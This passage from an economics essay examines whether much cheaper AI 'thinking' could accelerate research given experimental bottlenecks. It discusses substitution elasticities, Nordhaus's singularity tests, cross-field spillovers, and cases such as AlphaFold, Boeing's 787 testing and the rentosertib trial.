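- **Economics** spends only 0.5 per cent of its university research money on equipment. But a project that uses confidential US census records needs official approval and access to a secure data centre, and some questions need data that nobody has collected.
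- **Materials discovery** can begin entirely on a computer. GNoME, another DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. Researchers still have to make a material to learn whether it is useful.

A software company can check in minutes whether its code runs, but it may need months of sales to learn whether customers want the product. The cognition share of 0.87 used above for business software may therefore be too high.

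### AI research as the hard case

Many ideas in AI research need large computing runs to test, and those runs count as experiments. The field still ranks tenth lowest on Fourie's measure, below applied mathematics, because it involves so little physical work. The only sure way to learn whether a training method works on a very large model is to train one, whereas a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid with little computation. This difference from mathematics is easy to miss because AI research happens entirely on computers.

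Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates for four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 point in opposite directions, depending on whether experiments are measured as total research computing or as near-frontier runs. (An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, so they read the second as roughly zero.) They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | Total research computing | Near-frontier experiments |
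|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but this is true only of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, calculating computing prices differently lowers the estimate below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out complements.

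Another check is evidence against the left-hand column, which uses total computing to measure experiments. If that were the right measure, the estimate should barely change after allowing for the size of each company's training runs, but it falls from 2.58 to −0.10.

A more basic problem with the right-hand column is that it treats research computing as a constant third of training computing, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The other data are also patchy. Headcounts include sales and office staff, many wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guessed.

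The elasticity matters because a low value would prevent a software intelligence explosion in almost any realistic case. With a fixed stock of research computing and an elasticity below 1, an explosion would require each advance to make the next one much easier to find. Human researchers alone could then set one off too, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The spread index is less sensitive to how AI research is classified. If $50 billion of the $200 billion assumed for business software is really experiment-intensive AI research, the index falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

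### Cognition shares after thinking becomes cheap

All these figures are based on today's costs. If σ is below 1, each field's cognition share falls as thinking gets cheaper, just as the machine share falls in Jones's model. A field that now spends most of its money on thinking could eventually spend most of it on experiments.

The table follows university research with a field-level elasticity of 0.5. It assumes that each group of fields keeps a constant share of total spending, as happens when ε is 1.

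| Fall in the price of thinking relative to experiments | Cognition share, thought-intensive fields | Cognition share, experiment-intensive fields | Spread index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 27% | 0.12 |
| 10-fold | 68% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 100-fold | 40% | 4% | 0.16 |
| 1,000-fold | 17% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 10,000-fold | 6% | 0.4% | 0.03 |

The index rises at first because thinking soon accounts for little of the cost in experiment-intensive fields but still much of it in the others. It then falls as experiments come to dominate costs in every field. Reallocation would therefore add the most flexibility when thinking first becomes cheap, and very little later.

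Fields with no experiments are an exception, because their cognition share stays at 100 per cent however cheap thinking becomes. It therefore matters a great deal whether a field like algebra needs a few experiments or none.

New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed several central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. If AI likewise creates new thinking tasks, cognition shares would fall more slowly than in the table.

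For AI research, it is unclear even whether cheaper thinking would raise or lower the share of the budget spent on it. Suppose thinking and computing runs each take half the budget, and thinking becomes ten times cheaper relative to the runs. Thinking's share would rise to 97 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 2.58, but fall to 9 per cent if it were zero.

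## Whether progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another

The two sides disagree mainly about the cross-field elasticity ε. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat overall progress as an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics can offset a standstill in medicine. Clancy, like Jones and Tonetti, expects the slow parts to hold back overall progress. Nobody has measured ε for research, and its value depends partly on what people mean by overall progress.

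### What an average of growth rates assumes

Suppose knowledge in every field now grows by 1 per cent a year, and thought-intensive fields have a weight of 0.1 in the average. For average growth to rise tenfold, to 10 per cent a year, the thought-intensive fields would have to speed up 100-fold if all other fields made no progress (0.1 × 100 = 10), or 91-fold if the others kept their present pace. Mathematics, statistics and computer science receive only 4.4 per cent of university research money. If that share were their weight and all other fields made no progress, they would have to speed up about 230-fold.

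A tenfold average brings a century of progress in a decade only if the weight stays at 0.1 for all ten years. Whether it does depends on ε. If the fields' accumulated knowledge combines through a CES function, overall growth in any year is

s × (growth of fast fields) + (1 − s) × (growth of slow fields)

where s is the fast fields' current weight. The ratio s/(1 − s) grows at a rate of (ε − 1)/ε times the gap between the two growth rates. **A fixed-weight average therefore amounts to assuming that ε is exactly 1.** Below 1, the weight drifts toward the slow fields, and above 1 it drifts toward the fast ones.

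The drift is rapid when the gap is large. In the table, thought-intensive fields grow a hundred times as fast as today for ten years while nothing else grows.

| Cross-field elasticity (ε) | Weight of fast fields after ten years | Progress in the decade, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost zero | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.5% | 62 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 94% | 550 |

With ε at 0.5, overall progress starts at ten times today's pace but falls below today's pace after about two and a half years. Even unlimited progress in mathematics would add only as much as about a decade of ordinary progress.

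### A thousandfold increase in thinking

The next example adds reallocation. Field A needs no experiments and receives 10 per cent of research spending. Field B receives the rest. It has a cognition share of 0.3 and a field-level elasticity σ of 0.5. Total thinking rises a thousandfold while experiments stay fixed.

If each field gets a thousand times as much thinking, field A progresses a thousand times as fast and field B about 1.43 times as fast. The table shows the combined speed for different values of ε, both when thinking can move between the fields and when it can't.

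| Cross-field elasticity (ε) | Overall pace without reallocation | Overall pace with reallocation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | none |
| 2 | 18 | 51 | none |

Field B starts with 73 per cent of all thinking because it is much larger than A. Once experiments limit B, most of its extra thinking adds little to its progress. With ε at 2, funders do best to move almost all of that extra thinking to A. A then progresses about 3,700 times as fast as today, instead of 1,000 times, while B slows only slightly, from 1.43 to 1.37 times today's pace. With ε at 0.5, the same as σ, funders do best to move none.

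The results for high ε also assume that a thousand times as much thinking gives a thousand times as many results in A. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated work, A would speed up about 180-fold. The overall pace at ε = 2 without reallocation would then fall from 18 to about 6. At ε = 0.5 it would stay at 1.6.

This example combines how fast each field is moving, as earlier sections did, whereas the average of growth rates combines each field's accumulated knowledge. The difference matters most when a field stops progressing. At ε = 1, a year without new medical results would bring overall progress to zero if we combine speeds. If we combine accumulated knowledge, what medicine has already learned still counts, so progress in other fields still raises the total.

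Combining accumulated knowledge makes the choice of ε matter even more. If knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year, the same thousandfold increase without reallocation would produce about 1,000 years' worth of progress in the first decade at ε = 1, but only about 25 years' worth at ε = 0.5.

### Two conditions for removing the ceiling

If σ is below 1 in every field that needs experiments, cheap thinking can remove the ceiling on overall progress only if both of these conditions hold:

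1. At least one field needs essentially no experiments.
2. The cross-field elasticity ε is at least 1.

Without the first condition, every field has its own ceiling, so total progress is limited however the fields are combined. Suppose experiments make up 1 per cent of field A's costs. If ε = 2 and equipment stays where it is, overall progress cannot exceed 4.3 times today's pace. If equipment could move freely, the ceiling would rise to about 630 times today's pace, but field B would have to give up 99.8 per cent of its experiments.

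Without the second condition, infinite output in A still leaves the total finite.

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee fast progress. An ε of 1 is just high enough to remove the ceiling, but making overall progress ten times as fast as today still takes about 110 million times as much thinking, even if thinking can move freely between fields. At ε = 2, it takes about 130 times as much.

### Which way labour moves

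Economists have studied the same problem for industries since 1967, when William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* divided the economy into a progressive sector, which uses new technology, and a stagnant one, which uses only labour. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did decades ago, but his pay has to keep up with pay in car factories, so haircuts become more expensive relative to cars. Baumol argued that labour would move toward the stagnant sector and that the growth of the whole economy would eventually fall to zero.

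Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, worked out when labour moves that way. In their model, sectors differ only in how fast their productivity grows, and consumers substitute between the sectors' products with a constant elasticity ε. For two sectors that produce only consumer goods, the model gives:

- growth in relative employment = (ε − 1) × the gap in productivity growth
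- growth in relative output = ε × the gap in productivity growth

For example, suppose productivity grows 10 percentage points a year faster in theoretical fields than in medicine. If ε is 0.5, employment in the theoretical fields falls by 5 per cent a year relative to medicine, although their relative output rises by 5 per cent. If ε is 1, relative employment stays the same and relative output rises by 10 per cent. If ε is 2, relative employment rises by 10 per cent and relative output by 20 per cent.

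The evidence fits an ε below 1. Ngai and Pissarides cite work by Simon Kuznets and Angus Maddison on more than a dozen countries, going back to the nineteenth century. The broad pattern matches what the model predicts when productivity grows fastest in agriculture and slowest in services. They also cite a comparison of countries by Irving Kravis and colleagues, who found that spending shares varied much more than the shares of real goods and services consumed. With a low ε, consumers keep buying roughly the same mix when relative prices change, so price changes mainly affect how spending is divided.

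Another possible explanation is that people want more services as they grow richer, whatever happens to prices. Ngai and Pissarides accept that both effects can operate at once, so the movement of labour alone doesn't give a precise value for ε.

They disagree with Baumol that growth must fall to zero. Baumol's argument leaves out capital, and when they include it, the economy can grow at a steady rate even while labour moves to the slow sectors. But they measure that growth in units of manufactured goods. Measured by what consumers value, growth in their model still slows as spending shifts to the slow sectors, though it stays above zero because better machines keep helping every sector.

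In the model, labour moves out of fast-progressing sectors only where they make consumer goods. The share of labour that makes machines and materials for other sectors stays constant. Mathematics might therefore keep its importance if other fields use its results as tools, even if few people want theorems for their own sake.

### Nordhaus's test

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) asks whether computing could cause explosive economic growth. In his analysis, the answer depends on whether information can replace conventional goods and inputs such as labour, energy and raw materials. He tests this separately for consumption and production.

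The consumption test comes closer to measuring ε. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across 89 categories of US consumption between 1929 and 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost share of spending slightly, which implies an elasticity below 1. These shifts in spending slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Information goods were a partial exception. Prices fell steadily in a group of six categories that included telephones, internet services and information equipment, and the group's share of spending rose in every period. The share spent on computers grew from about 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in the decade after 2000, as one would expect with an elasticity of 1.25. But Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand across the six categories.

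Even with a high elasticity in consumption, overall growth would level off at the growth rate of the fast sector rather than accelerate without limit. In research, a high ε would likewise let overall progress approach the pace of mathematics, but overall progress would keep accelerating only if something else kept speeding up mathematics.

In Nordhaus's model, growth can become unlimited only through production. If information capital can readily replace labour, it takes over a growing share of production, and the economy can use its output to make more information capital. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, in which technical progress makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year. Growth took off after about 70 years.

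Nordhaus compared changes in the price of information capital with changes in its share of all private capital to see whether businesses substitute toward it. In this comparison, a figure above 1 means the share rose as the price fell.

| Type of capital | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
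| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

The decline in all three rows since 2000 is evidence against the view that cheap computing will come to dominate the economy. But the method is crude, because it attributes every change in share to price, including changes caused by new uses. It can also give absurd results when prices barely move, such as an elasticity of 387 for research and development between 1989 and 2000.

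Nordhaus then applied six tests of whether explosive growth, which he defined as more than 20 per cent a year, was approaching. Two were weakly positive, as capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising. At their existing rates, both shares would take about a century or more to reach the levels associated with explosive growth in his simulation. The test of substitution between capital and labour was ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1. The other three tests, including the one for accelerating productivity, were negative. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

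His evidence supports a value of ε around or somewhat below 1 for consumer goods. His forecast has much weaker support, because most of the data end by 2015 and extending trends from before modern AI would miss a sudden change.

### Newer evidence

A tracker at Stanford University updates the test every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list, and as of July 2026 its researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. They rated the indicators as follows:

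- **Strong evidence:** capital's share of income, and the share of software and R&D in business assets.
- **Mild evidence:** real interest rates, electricity generation, and two other measures of information capital.
- **Neutral:** six indicators, including growth in output and in both measures of productivity.

The two strong ratings are less striking than they sound, because the researchers compare recent data with a trend held flat from 2010. An indicator can score highly just by continuing to rise as it did before, and the researchers say both of these indicators are continuing their historical trends. They also dropped Nordhaus's test of substitution between capital and labour because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, so the tracker gives only indirect evidence about substitution.

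Some economists read the 2025 data more optimistically. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics points out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment there fell. He concludes that AI is contributing a great deal to productivity growth. He may be right, but rising productivity in a fast sector is consistent with any value of ε, so it doesn't show whether that sector's gains make up for slow growth elsewhere.

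Businesses are betting on large gains from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the growth that would justify companies' AI spending. They get an expected long-run rate of about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk. Growth at that rate would double the economy about every ten years. Investors could expect it because they think digital output can replace physical output, or because they expect robots to speed up physical work, so we can't infer much about ε from the estimate.

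*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people or AI can do virtually, and a physical sector, which needs bodies, machines or personal contact. In this model, the benefits of more AI level off if the two sectors are complements, but not if they are substitutes. Most of the dispute between economists and AI experts can then be expressed as a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one sector's output can replace the other's.

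They take their value for that number from Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing, which is weak evidence on whether theorems can replace medical trials. They also cite evidence that contributions to science get smaller as the numbers of researchers and publications grow. That fits complementarity, but it also fits the simpler explanation that good ideas get harder to find.

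The COVID-19 pandemic provides evidence for both sides. Epoch AI takes the small fall in US output as a sign that remote work can replace much in-person work. Kording and Marinescu point to schools, where pupils in districts that taught online did significantly worse. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, acknowledges a similar problem with its figures. Output statistics may count a video appointment with a doctor the same as a visit even if the care is worse, so substitution can look easier in the data than it was for the people affected.

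### Four measures of overall progress

ε can't have one correct value, because it depends on what people count as progress. The table applies four measures to the thousandfold example, in which field A needs no experiments and field B is mostly experimental. The ranges run from no reallocation to free reallocation, and the first row of figures treats all results as equally valuable.

| Measure of progress | Assumed ε | Overall pace, as a multiple of today's |
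|---|---|---|
| Number of results | Infinite | 101 to 370 |
| AI capability | 2 | 18 to 51 |
| Economic productivity | 0.9 to 1 | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| Health | Only field B counts | 1.4 |

If progress is measured by the number of results, a new theorem counts the same as a completed drug trial, and the two are perfect substitutes. This measure overstates progress in fast fields. For example, OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts would count as more progress than 700 successful trials.

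**AI capability.** The high ε reflects Davidson's argument that different routes to better AI can replace one another. The figures in the table also hold only if one route, which accounts for a tenth of the spending, needs no large computing runs. If every route needs them, AI capability has a ceiling too.

**Economic productivity.** Statisticians weight goods by what people spend on them. The range for ε comes from figures for whole industries by Oberfield and Raval and by Baqaee and Farhi. These are only a rough guide to research fields.

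The result also depends heavily on the prices used. Suppose ε is 0.5, so field A's results lose most of their value as they become abundant. Total output then rises 101-fold when valued at prices from before the boom, but only 1.43-fold at prices from after it. Nordhaus avoids this problem by using an index that updates the weights as spending changes.

Official statistics could also be missing gains from information technology. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist when Nordhaus was writing, argued that they leave out much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agrees that they understate progress in some products, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should have unexplained jumps in productivity. He found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

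**Health.** A proof in number theory doesn't directly help a cancer patient. Barnett similarly argues that a starving person has little use for more housing or refrigerators. In the example, health therefore improves only as fast as field B, at 1.43 times today's pace. Mathematics can raise that figure only by making medical research more productive, for instance by helping researchers learn more from each trial.

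## Whether mathematics, software and theory reduce the experiments other fields need

Mathematics can help medical researchers learn more from each test. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to screen US Army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from ten recruits and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all ten, and after a positive one the laboratory would test each recruit separately. If one recruit in a hundred is infected, this method takes about 20 tests per hundred recruits instead of 100.

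If mathematics, software or theory reduces the experiments another field needs, that is a spillover, meaning knowledge from one field that makes another more productive. Society then gets more medicine, for example, from the same laboratories and trials, whereas reallocation gives it more mathematics in place of something else.

### How spillovers raise the ceiling

In the formula for a single field, let b be the yield of an experiment, meaning how much researchers learn from it compared with today:

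Y = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · (b · E)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below 1 and cognition grows without limit while experiments stay at today's level, Y approaches a ceiling of b × (1 − a)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is proportional to b, the yield of experiments. For a field with σ = 0.5 and a cognition share of a = 0.3, doubling the yield raises the ceiling from 1.43 to 2.86 times today's pace.

The same is true of overall progress, even when the cross-field elasticity ε is below 1. In the earlier example, thinking increases a thousandfold and a field with no experiments receives a tenth of the money. If ε is 0.5, overall progress is limited to 1.6 times today's pace, with or without reallocation. Doubling the yield of experiments in the other field raises that limit to 3.2 times, and a fivefold increase in yield, like Dorfman's, raises it to 7.9 times.

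Spillovers also help a field more when thinking is plentiful. With today's amount of thinking, doubling the yield of experiments speeds up the field by only 54 per cent, because the thinking still takes as long as before.

To remove the ceiling, the yield would have to keep rising as mathematical knowledge grew. If each doubling of that knowledge raised the yield by 7 per cent, for example, a thousandfold increase would double it. But many experiments have a maximum yield. A yes-or-no test provides the most information when both answers are equally likely, and no method of combining such tests can get more from each one. For the army recruits, this means that at least about 8 tests are needed per hundred people. Each pooled test could therefore replace at most about 12 individual tests, and Dorfman's simple scheme already replaces 5.

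Spillovers are hard to separate from substitution within a field. If an army doctor had invented pooling, it would count as medical researchers using thought to save experiments, which σ already covers. An estimate of σ that spans several decades probably includes some methods borrowed from other fields, so adding a full allowance for spillovers would count those savings twice.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also give the yield of research a separate role. They model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. They think AI has helped most with design so far, and warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. Multiplying the terms models only a weak bottleneck, though, because a tenfold gain in design fully makes up for testing that is ten times slower.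 It could not do so in the CES formula with σ below 1.

### How knowledge moves between fields

Citations show roughly which fields help which. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. They counted an article as one step from invention if a patent cites it directly, two steps if it is cited only by such an article, and so on. They found that 80 per cent of articles with at least one citation connect to a patent, typically in two to four steps. Computer science is among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics is among the most distant.

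The long distance for mathematics could mean that inventors rarely need it, or that its results reach them through physics, statistics or engineering. Citations can't distinguish these well, partly because scientists stop citing a result once it becomes standard. For example, few medical papers that use a t-test cite its original source. A newer measure in *Spillovers from science*, by Martin, Shah and colleagues, follows whole chains of citations and gives each paper a share of the value of the patents that rest on it. This measure accounts for long chains but still misses the influence of results that are used without being cited.

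Funders should not judge a field only by what people want from it directly if other fields build on its discoveries. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) models fields that build on their own and each other's past discoveries, and works out how to divide research money among them. The best allocation is a weighted average of two measures, how much consumers value a field's products and how much the field contributes to future discoveries throughout the network. The more patient the society, the more weight the second measure gets.

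A version of the model with two fields shows how much this can matter. Suppose nobody values mathematics for its own sake. Medicine draws 5 per cent of the knowledge it builds on from mathematics and the rest from earlier medicine, while mathematics builds only on itself. The best share of research resources for mathematics then depends on how fast new knowledge takes effect and how heavily society discounts the future:

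| Speed at which knowledge takes effect | Discount rate | Best share for mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the remaining gap a year | 5% a year | 5% |
| 20% of the remaining gap a year | 5% a year | 17% |
| 20% of the remaining gap a year | 1% a year | 50% |

Mathematics can therefore deserve a large budget even if medicine uses little of it and the public wants none. In the example, slow spillovers cut the best share from 17 to 5 per cent.

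Liu and Ma then build a network from more than 36 million patents in 131 classes of technology. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central classes. To check that citations track flows of knowledge, they use tax changes that made research cheaper in some sectors than in others. Extra innovation in one sector raises later innovation in the sectors that cite it, but not in the sectors it cites. They estimate that the best allocation of research would be worth as much as consuming about 8 per cent more every year in the United States, and 5.6 per cent more in Japan.

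These results support spillovers in general more than a special role for thought-intensive fields. Medical science is experiment-intensive, yet it is near the centre of the network as a source of knowledge. Patents also leave out most of mathematics. The main model assumes that the effect of a 1 per cent increase in one field's knowledge on another field never weakens as that knowledge grows, and it combines the products of different sectors with an elasticity of exactly 1. The model is a reasonable guide to moving some money between fields today, but it can't show whether spillovers would continue after a thousandfold increase in thinking.

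Chen, Liu and Ma (2025) extend the network to scientific papers in a set of slides also titled *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*. The most central scientific fields in 1960 were radiochemistry and nuclear physics. By 2020 they were machine learning and data science, and nine of the top ten were related to computing. That fits the idea that the rest of science now draws on software. Mathematics isn't in the top ten for 1960, 2000 or 2020. But the rankings look noisy. Nanotechnology is ninth among the sciences in 1960, before the word existed, and furniture ranks above software engineering in 2020.

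### AlphaFold and the laboratories it might have replaced

AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best-studied case of computation being brought into an experimental field. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released 365,000 predictions for free, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million proteins.

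Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first examined whether laboratories stopped doing the experiments. They counted the structures deposited in the field's public archive between 2017 and early 2024, about 62,000 after removing near-duplicates and proteins from the COVID-19 virus. **The rate of experimental work hardly changed.** More than 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Laboratories also didn't noticeably turn to the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

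One reason structural biologists carry on with experiments is that a prediction doesn't contain everything an experiment can reveal. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need its shape when a particular molecule is attached. About a tenth of the amino acid positions that AlphaFold predicts with very high confidence are also wrong. Structural biologists may also carry on because experiments are what they are trained to do. Hill and Stein doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leading journals still publish the results at the same rate.

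The predictions changed how researchers do the experiments. Most researchers use X-ray crystallography, which produces a pattern of scattered X-rays that they must convert into a shape. The easiest way is to start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers who had a similar protein used this shortcut about 40 percentage points more often than those who didn't. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points, and when researchers without a similar protein used the shortcut, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

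Yet the number of structures didn't rise much, which suggests this conversion was not the step that limited output. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes a US programme, run from 2000 to 2017, in which fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins selected for study led to a deposited structure. Most of the failures happen before there is an X-ray pattern to convert, when laboratories try to produce, purify and crystallise the protein. A method that predicted which proteins would survive those steps could raise the yield of experiments many times over, but that is not AlphaFold's main contribution.

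Hill and Stein studied AlphaFold's effect on wider protein research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that had none. AlphaFold's predictions added little for the first group, which made up about 8 per cent of the sample. Hill and Stein counted the papers about each group before and after 2021, leaving out papers that reported structures. Papers about the proteins without experimental structures rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and papers about the proteins without experimental structures were about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold.

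This is good evidence that a computational result changed what experimental scientists study, but weaker evidence that they learned more in total, because the comparison is relative. The estimate would also be positive if scientists had moved from well-known proteins to obscure ones and published the same number of papers.

The effect had not reached drug development by 2024. Hill and Stein found no increase in tests of whether potential drugs bind to the proteins whose structures were newly predicted. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work private. But a company can't learn from a protein's shape alone whether the protein causes disease. That takes experiments in cells and animals.

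Mohnen and Gans find a larger effect on experiments when they compare proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. Deposits for a fully covered protein were 41 per cent higher than they would have been with no usable prediction. The total can still be flat, because this figure measures how experiments are distributed among proteins. All of the increase came from follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in unusual shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer with entirely new kinds of fold.

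That shift could weaken later spillovers. AlphaFold was trained on roughly 130,000 experimental structures, which would cost around $13 billion to produce at $100,000 each. If laboratories now explore fewer unfamiliar proteins, the next system will have fewer unfamiliar structures to train on. A single laboratory has little reason to consider this, because it doesn't share in the benefit to future AI.

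The AlphaFold results support the view that readily available computation makes experiments more informative, but they give little evidence that it makes them less necessary. No one has yet used these results to estimate b.

### When simulation replaces a physical test

Simulation both succeeded and failed during the development of the Boeing 787 airliner. Around 1980, Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767. About 25 years later, it tested only 11 for the 787, a seventh as many, because engineers could discard most of the bad designs on a computer. The number of wing designs tested is a narrow measure of how much simulation reduced physical testing.

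Simulation of the aircraft's structure was less successful. In 2009 a test on a full-size airframe revealed a weakness where the wings join the body, which Boeing's computer models had not predicted. The company had to reinforce the joint, and the first flight was delayed from June to December.

The difference is probably how much engineers already knew. For airflow, they had equations and decades of wind-tunnel results to check their software against. The 787 was the first large airliner built mainly from carbon-fibre composites, so they had much less experience of how such a joint behaves under load. DeBardeleben argues more generally that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before an experiment, but that researchers need measurements to show where its predictions hold. More simulation therefore makes both new measurements and well-kept old ones more valuable.

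In the example with ε at 0.5, a sevenfold yield would raise the limit on overall progress from 1.6 to 11 times today's pace. But the wind-tunnel figure covers only one kind of test, in a field with unusually good equations, and the improvement took about 25 years, or roughly 8 per cent a year. Biologists have no equations for the whole human body comparable to those for airflow, so their simulations are more like Boeing's model of the joint.

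### Rentosertib

Drug development has the slowest experiments of the cases here. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company designed the drug with generative AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

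金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the company's announcement, describes the phase III trial of Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Doctors at 47 hospitals in China will recruit 320 patients, who will receive either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is receiving the drug. The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity over the year.

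A drug designed by hand would need the same kind of trial, because the doctors are measuring a slow decline and have to wait for it to happen.

More thinking could still help researchers learn more from the same number of patients in trials like this one. Statisticians can detect the same effect with fewer patients if they can predict part of each patient's decline from data collected at the start. A model that explained half of the variation between patients would halve the number needed, from 320 to 160. That would free hospital capacity to test another drug, although each patient would still take part for 52 weeks.

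The other way is to send better drugs into trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human testing wins approval. If AI raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs on average. This may be the most valuable contribution AI design could make to medicine, because most trial capacity now goes to drugs that fail. Rentosertib can't show whether AI is raising the success rate, because a conventional drug might also have succeeded. Researchers would need to compare the success rate of dozens of AI-designed drugs with that of conventional ones. If AI instead produces many more candidates of the usual quality, the main result will be a longer queue for trials.

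### How long results take to reach experiments

Useful mathematics has sometimes waited decades before it helped anyone do an experiment or a medical test.

| Result | Published | Use in laboratories or hospitals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johann Radon's formula for reconstructing an object from its projections, the mathematics behind CT scans | 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 years |
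| Dorfman's pooled testing | 1943 | Routine virus screening by blood banks, late 1990s | About 55 years |
| Compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from fewer measurements | 2006 | US clearance of MRI scanners that use it, 2017 | 11 years |
| AlphaFold2's predicted structures | 2021 | Starting point for most eligible crystal structures of unfamiliar proteins, early 2024 | Under 3 years |

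The delays seem to be getting shorter, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. The list also includes only results that eventually proved useful, and many theorems are never used in a laboratory.

The causes of delay matter more for a forecast, because AI can remove only some of them. The physicist Allan Cormack worked out the mathematics of CT scanning in the early 1960s without knowing that Radon had published it in 1917. An AI system that has read both the mathematical and the medical literature could make that connection in minutes. Even with that connection, nobody could have had a CT scan in 1917, because the method needs a computer.

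Dorfman's idea failed for a different reason. The syphilis test of the time became unreliable when a laboratory diluted an infected sample with eight or nine healthy ones. Pooling became useful on a large scale only after biologists had developed much more sensitive tests, so faster thinking in mathematics would have made no difference.

AlphaFold spread quickly because DeepMind released its predictions free, as structures that biologists could immediately use as a starting point for their existing methods. Biologists didn't need new collaborators either. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 692 heads of structural biology groups who adopted AlphaFold with 2,822 who did not, and found that adoption raised collaboration with computer scientists by only 0.48 per cent.

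A proof in number theory doesn't come with such a tool. AI could also help here, by searching for experimental uses of new theorems and writing the software to apply them. The hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in 2026 would be a natural test, but they are too recent for many to have been used in laboratories.

The last part of the delay, testing and approval, depends less on thinking. Hill and Stein describe saquinavir, an early HIV drug. Researchers published the structure of its target protein in 1989 and used it to design molecules that fit the protein. US regulators approved the drug in 1995, after about 6 years of development instead of the usual 10 to 15. The structure helped with the design, but regulators saved much of the time by creating a faster route to approval during the AIDS epidemic.

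## Whether effort is moving toward thought-intensive fields

Shifting effort between fields speeds up research only if thinking effort moves out of fields limited by experiments. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking in research, and they seldom move far from the subject they know.

### What it costs to make a scientist change direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money it takes to redirect a scientist, using the two ways the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants for biomedical research. Scientists can propose almost anything in the open channel, while in the targeted channel the NIH sets money aside for a topic and asks for applications. Myers used software to score how closely each targeted topic matched each scientist's earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare terms the two texts shared. He then looked at who applied,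 adjusting for the additional competitors that a large pot of money attracts.

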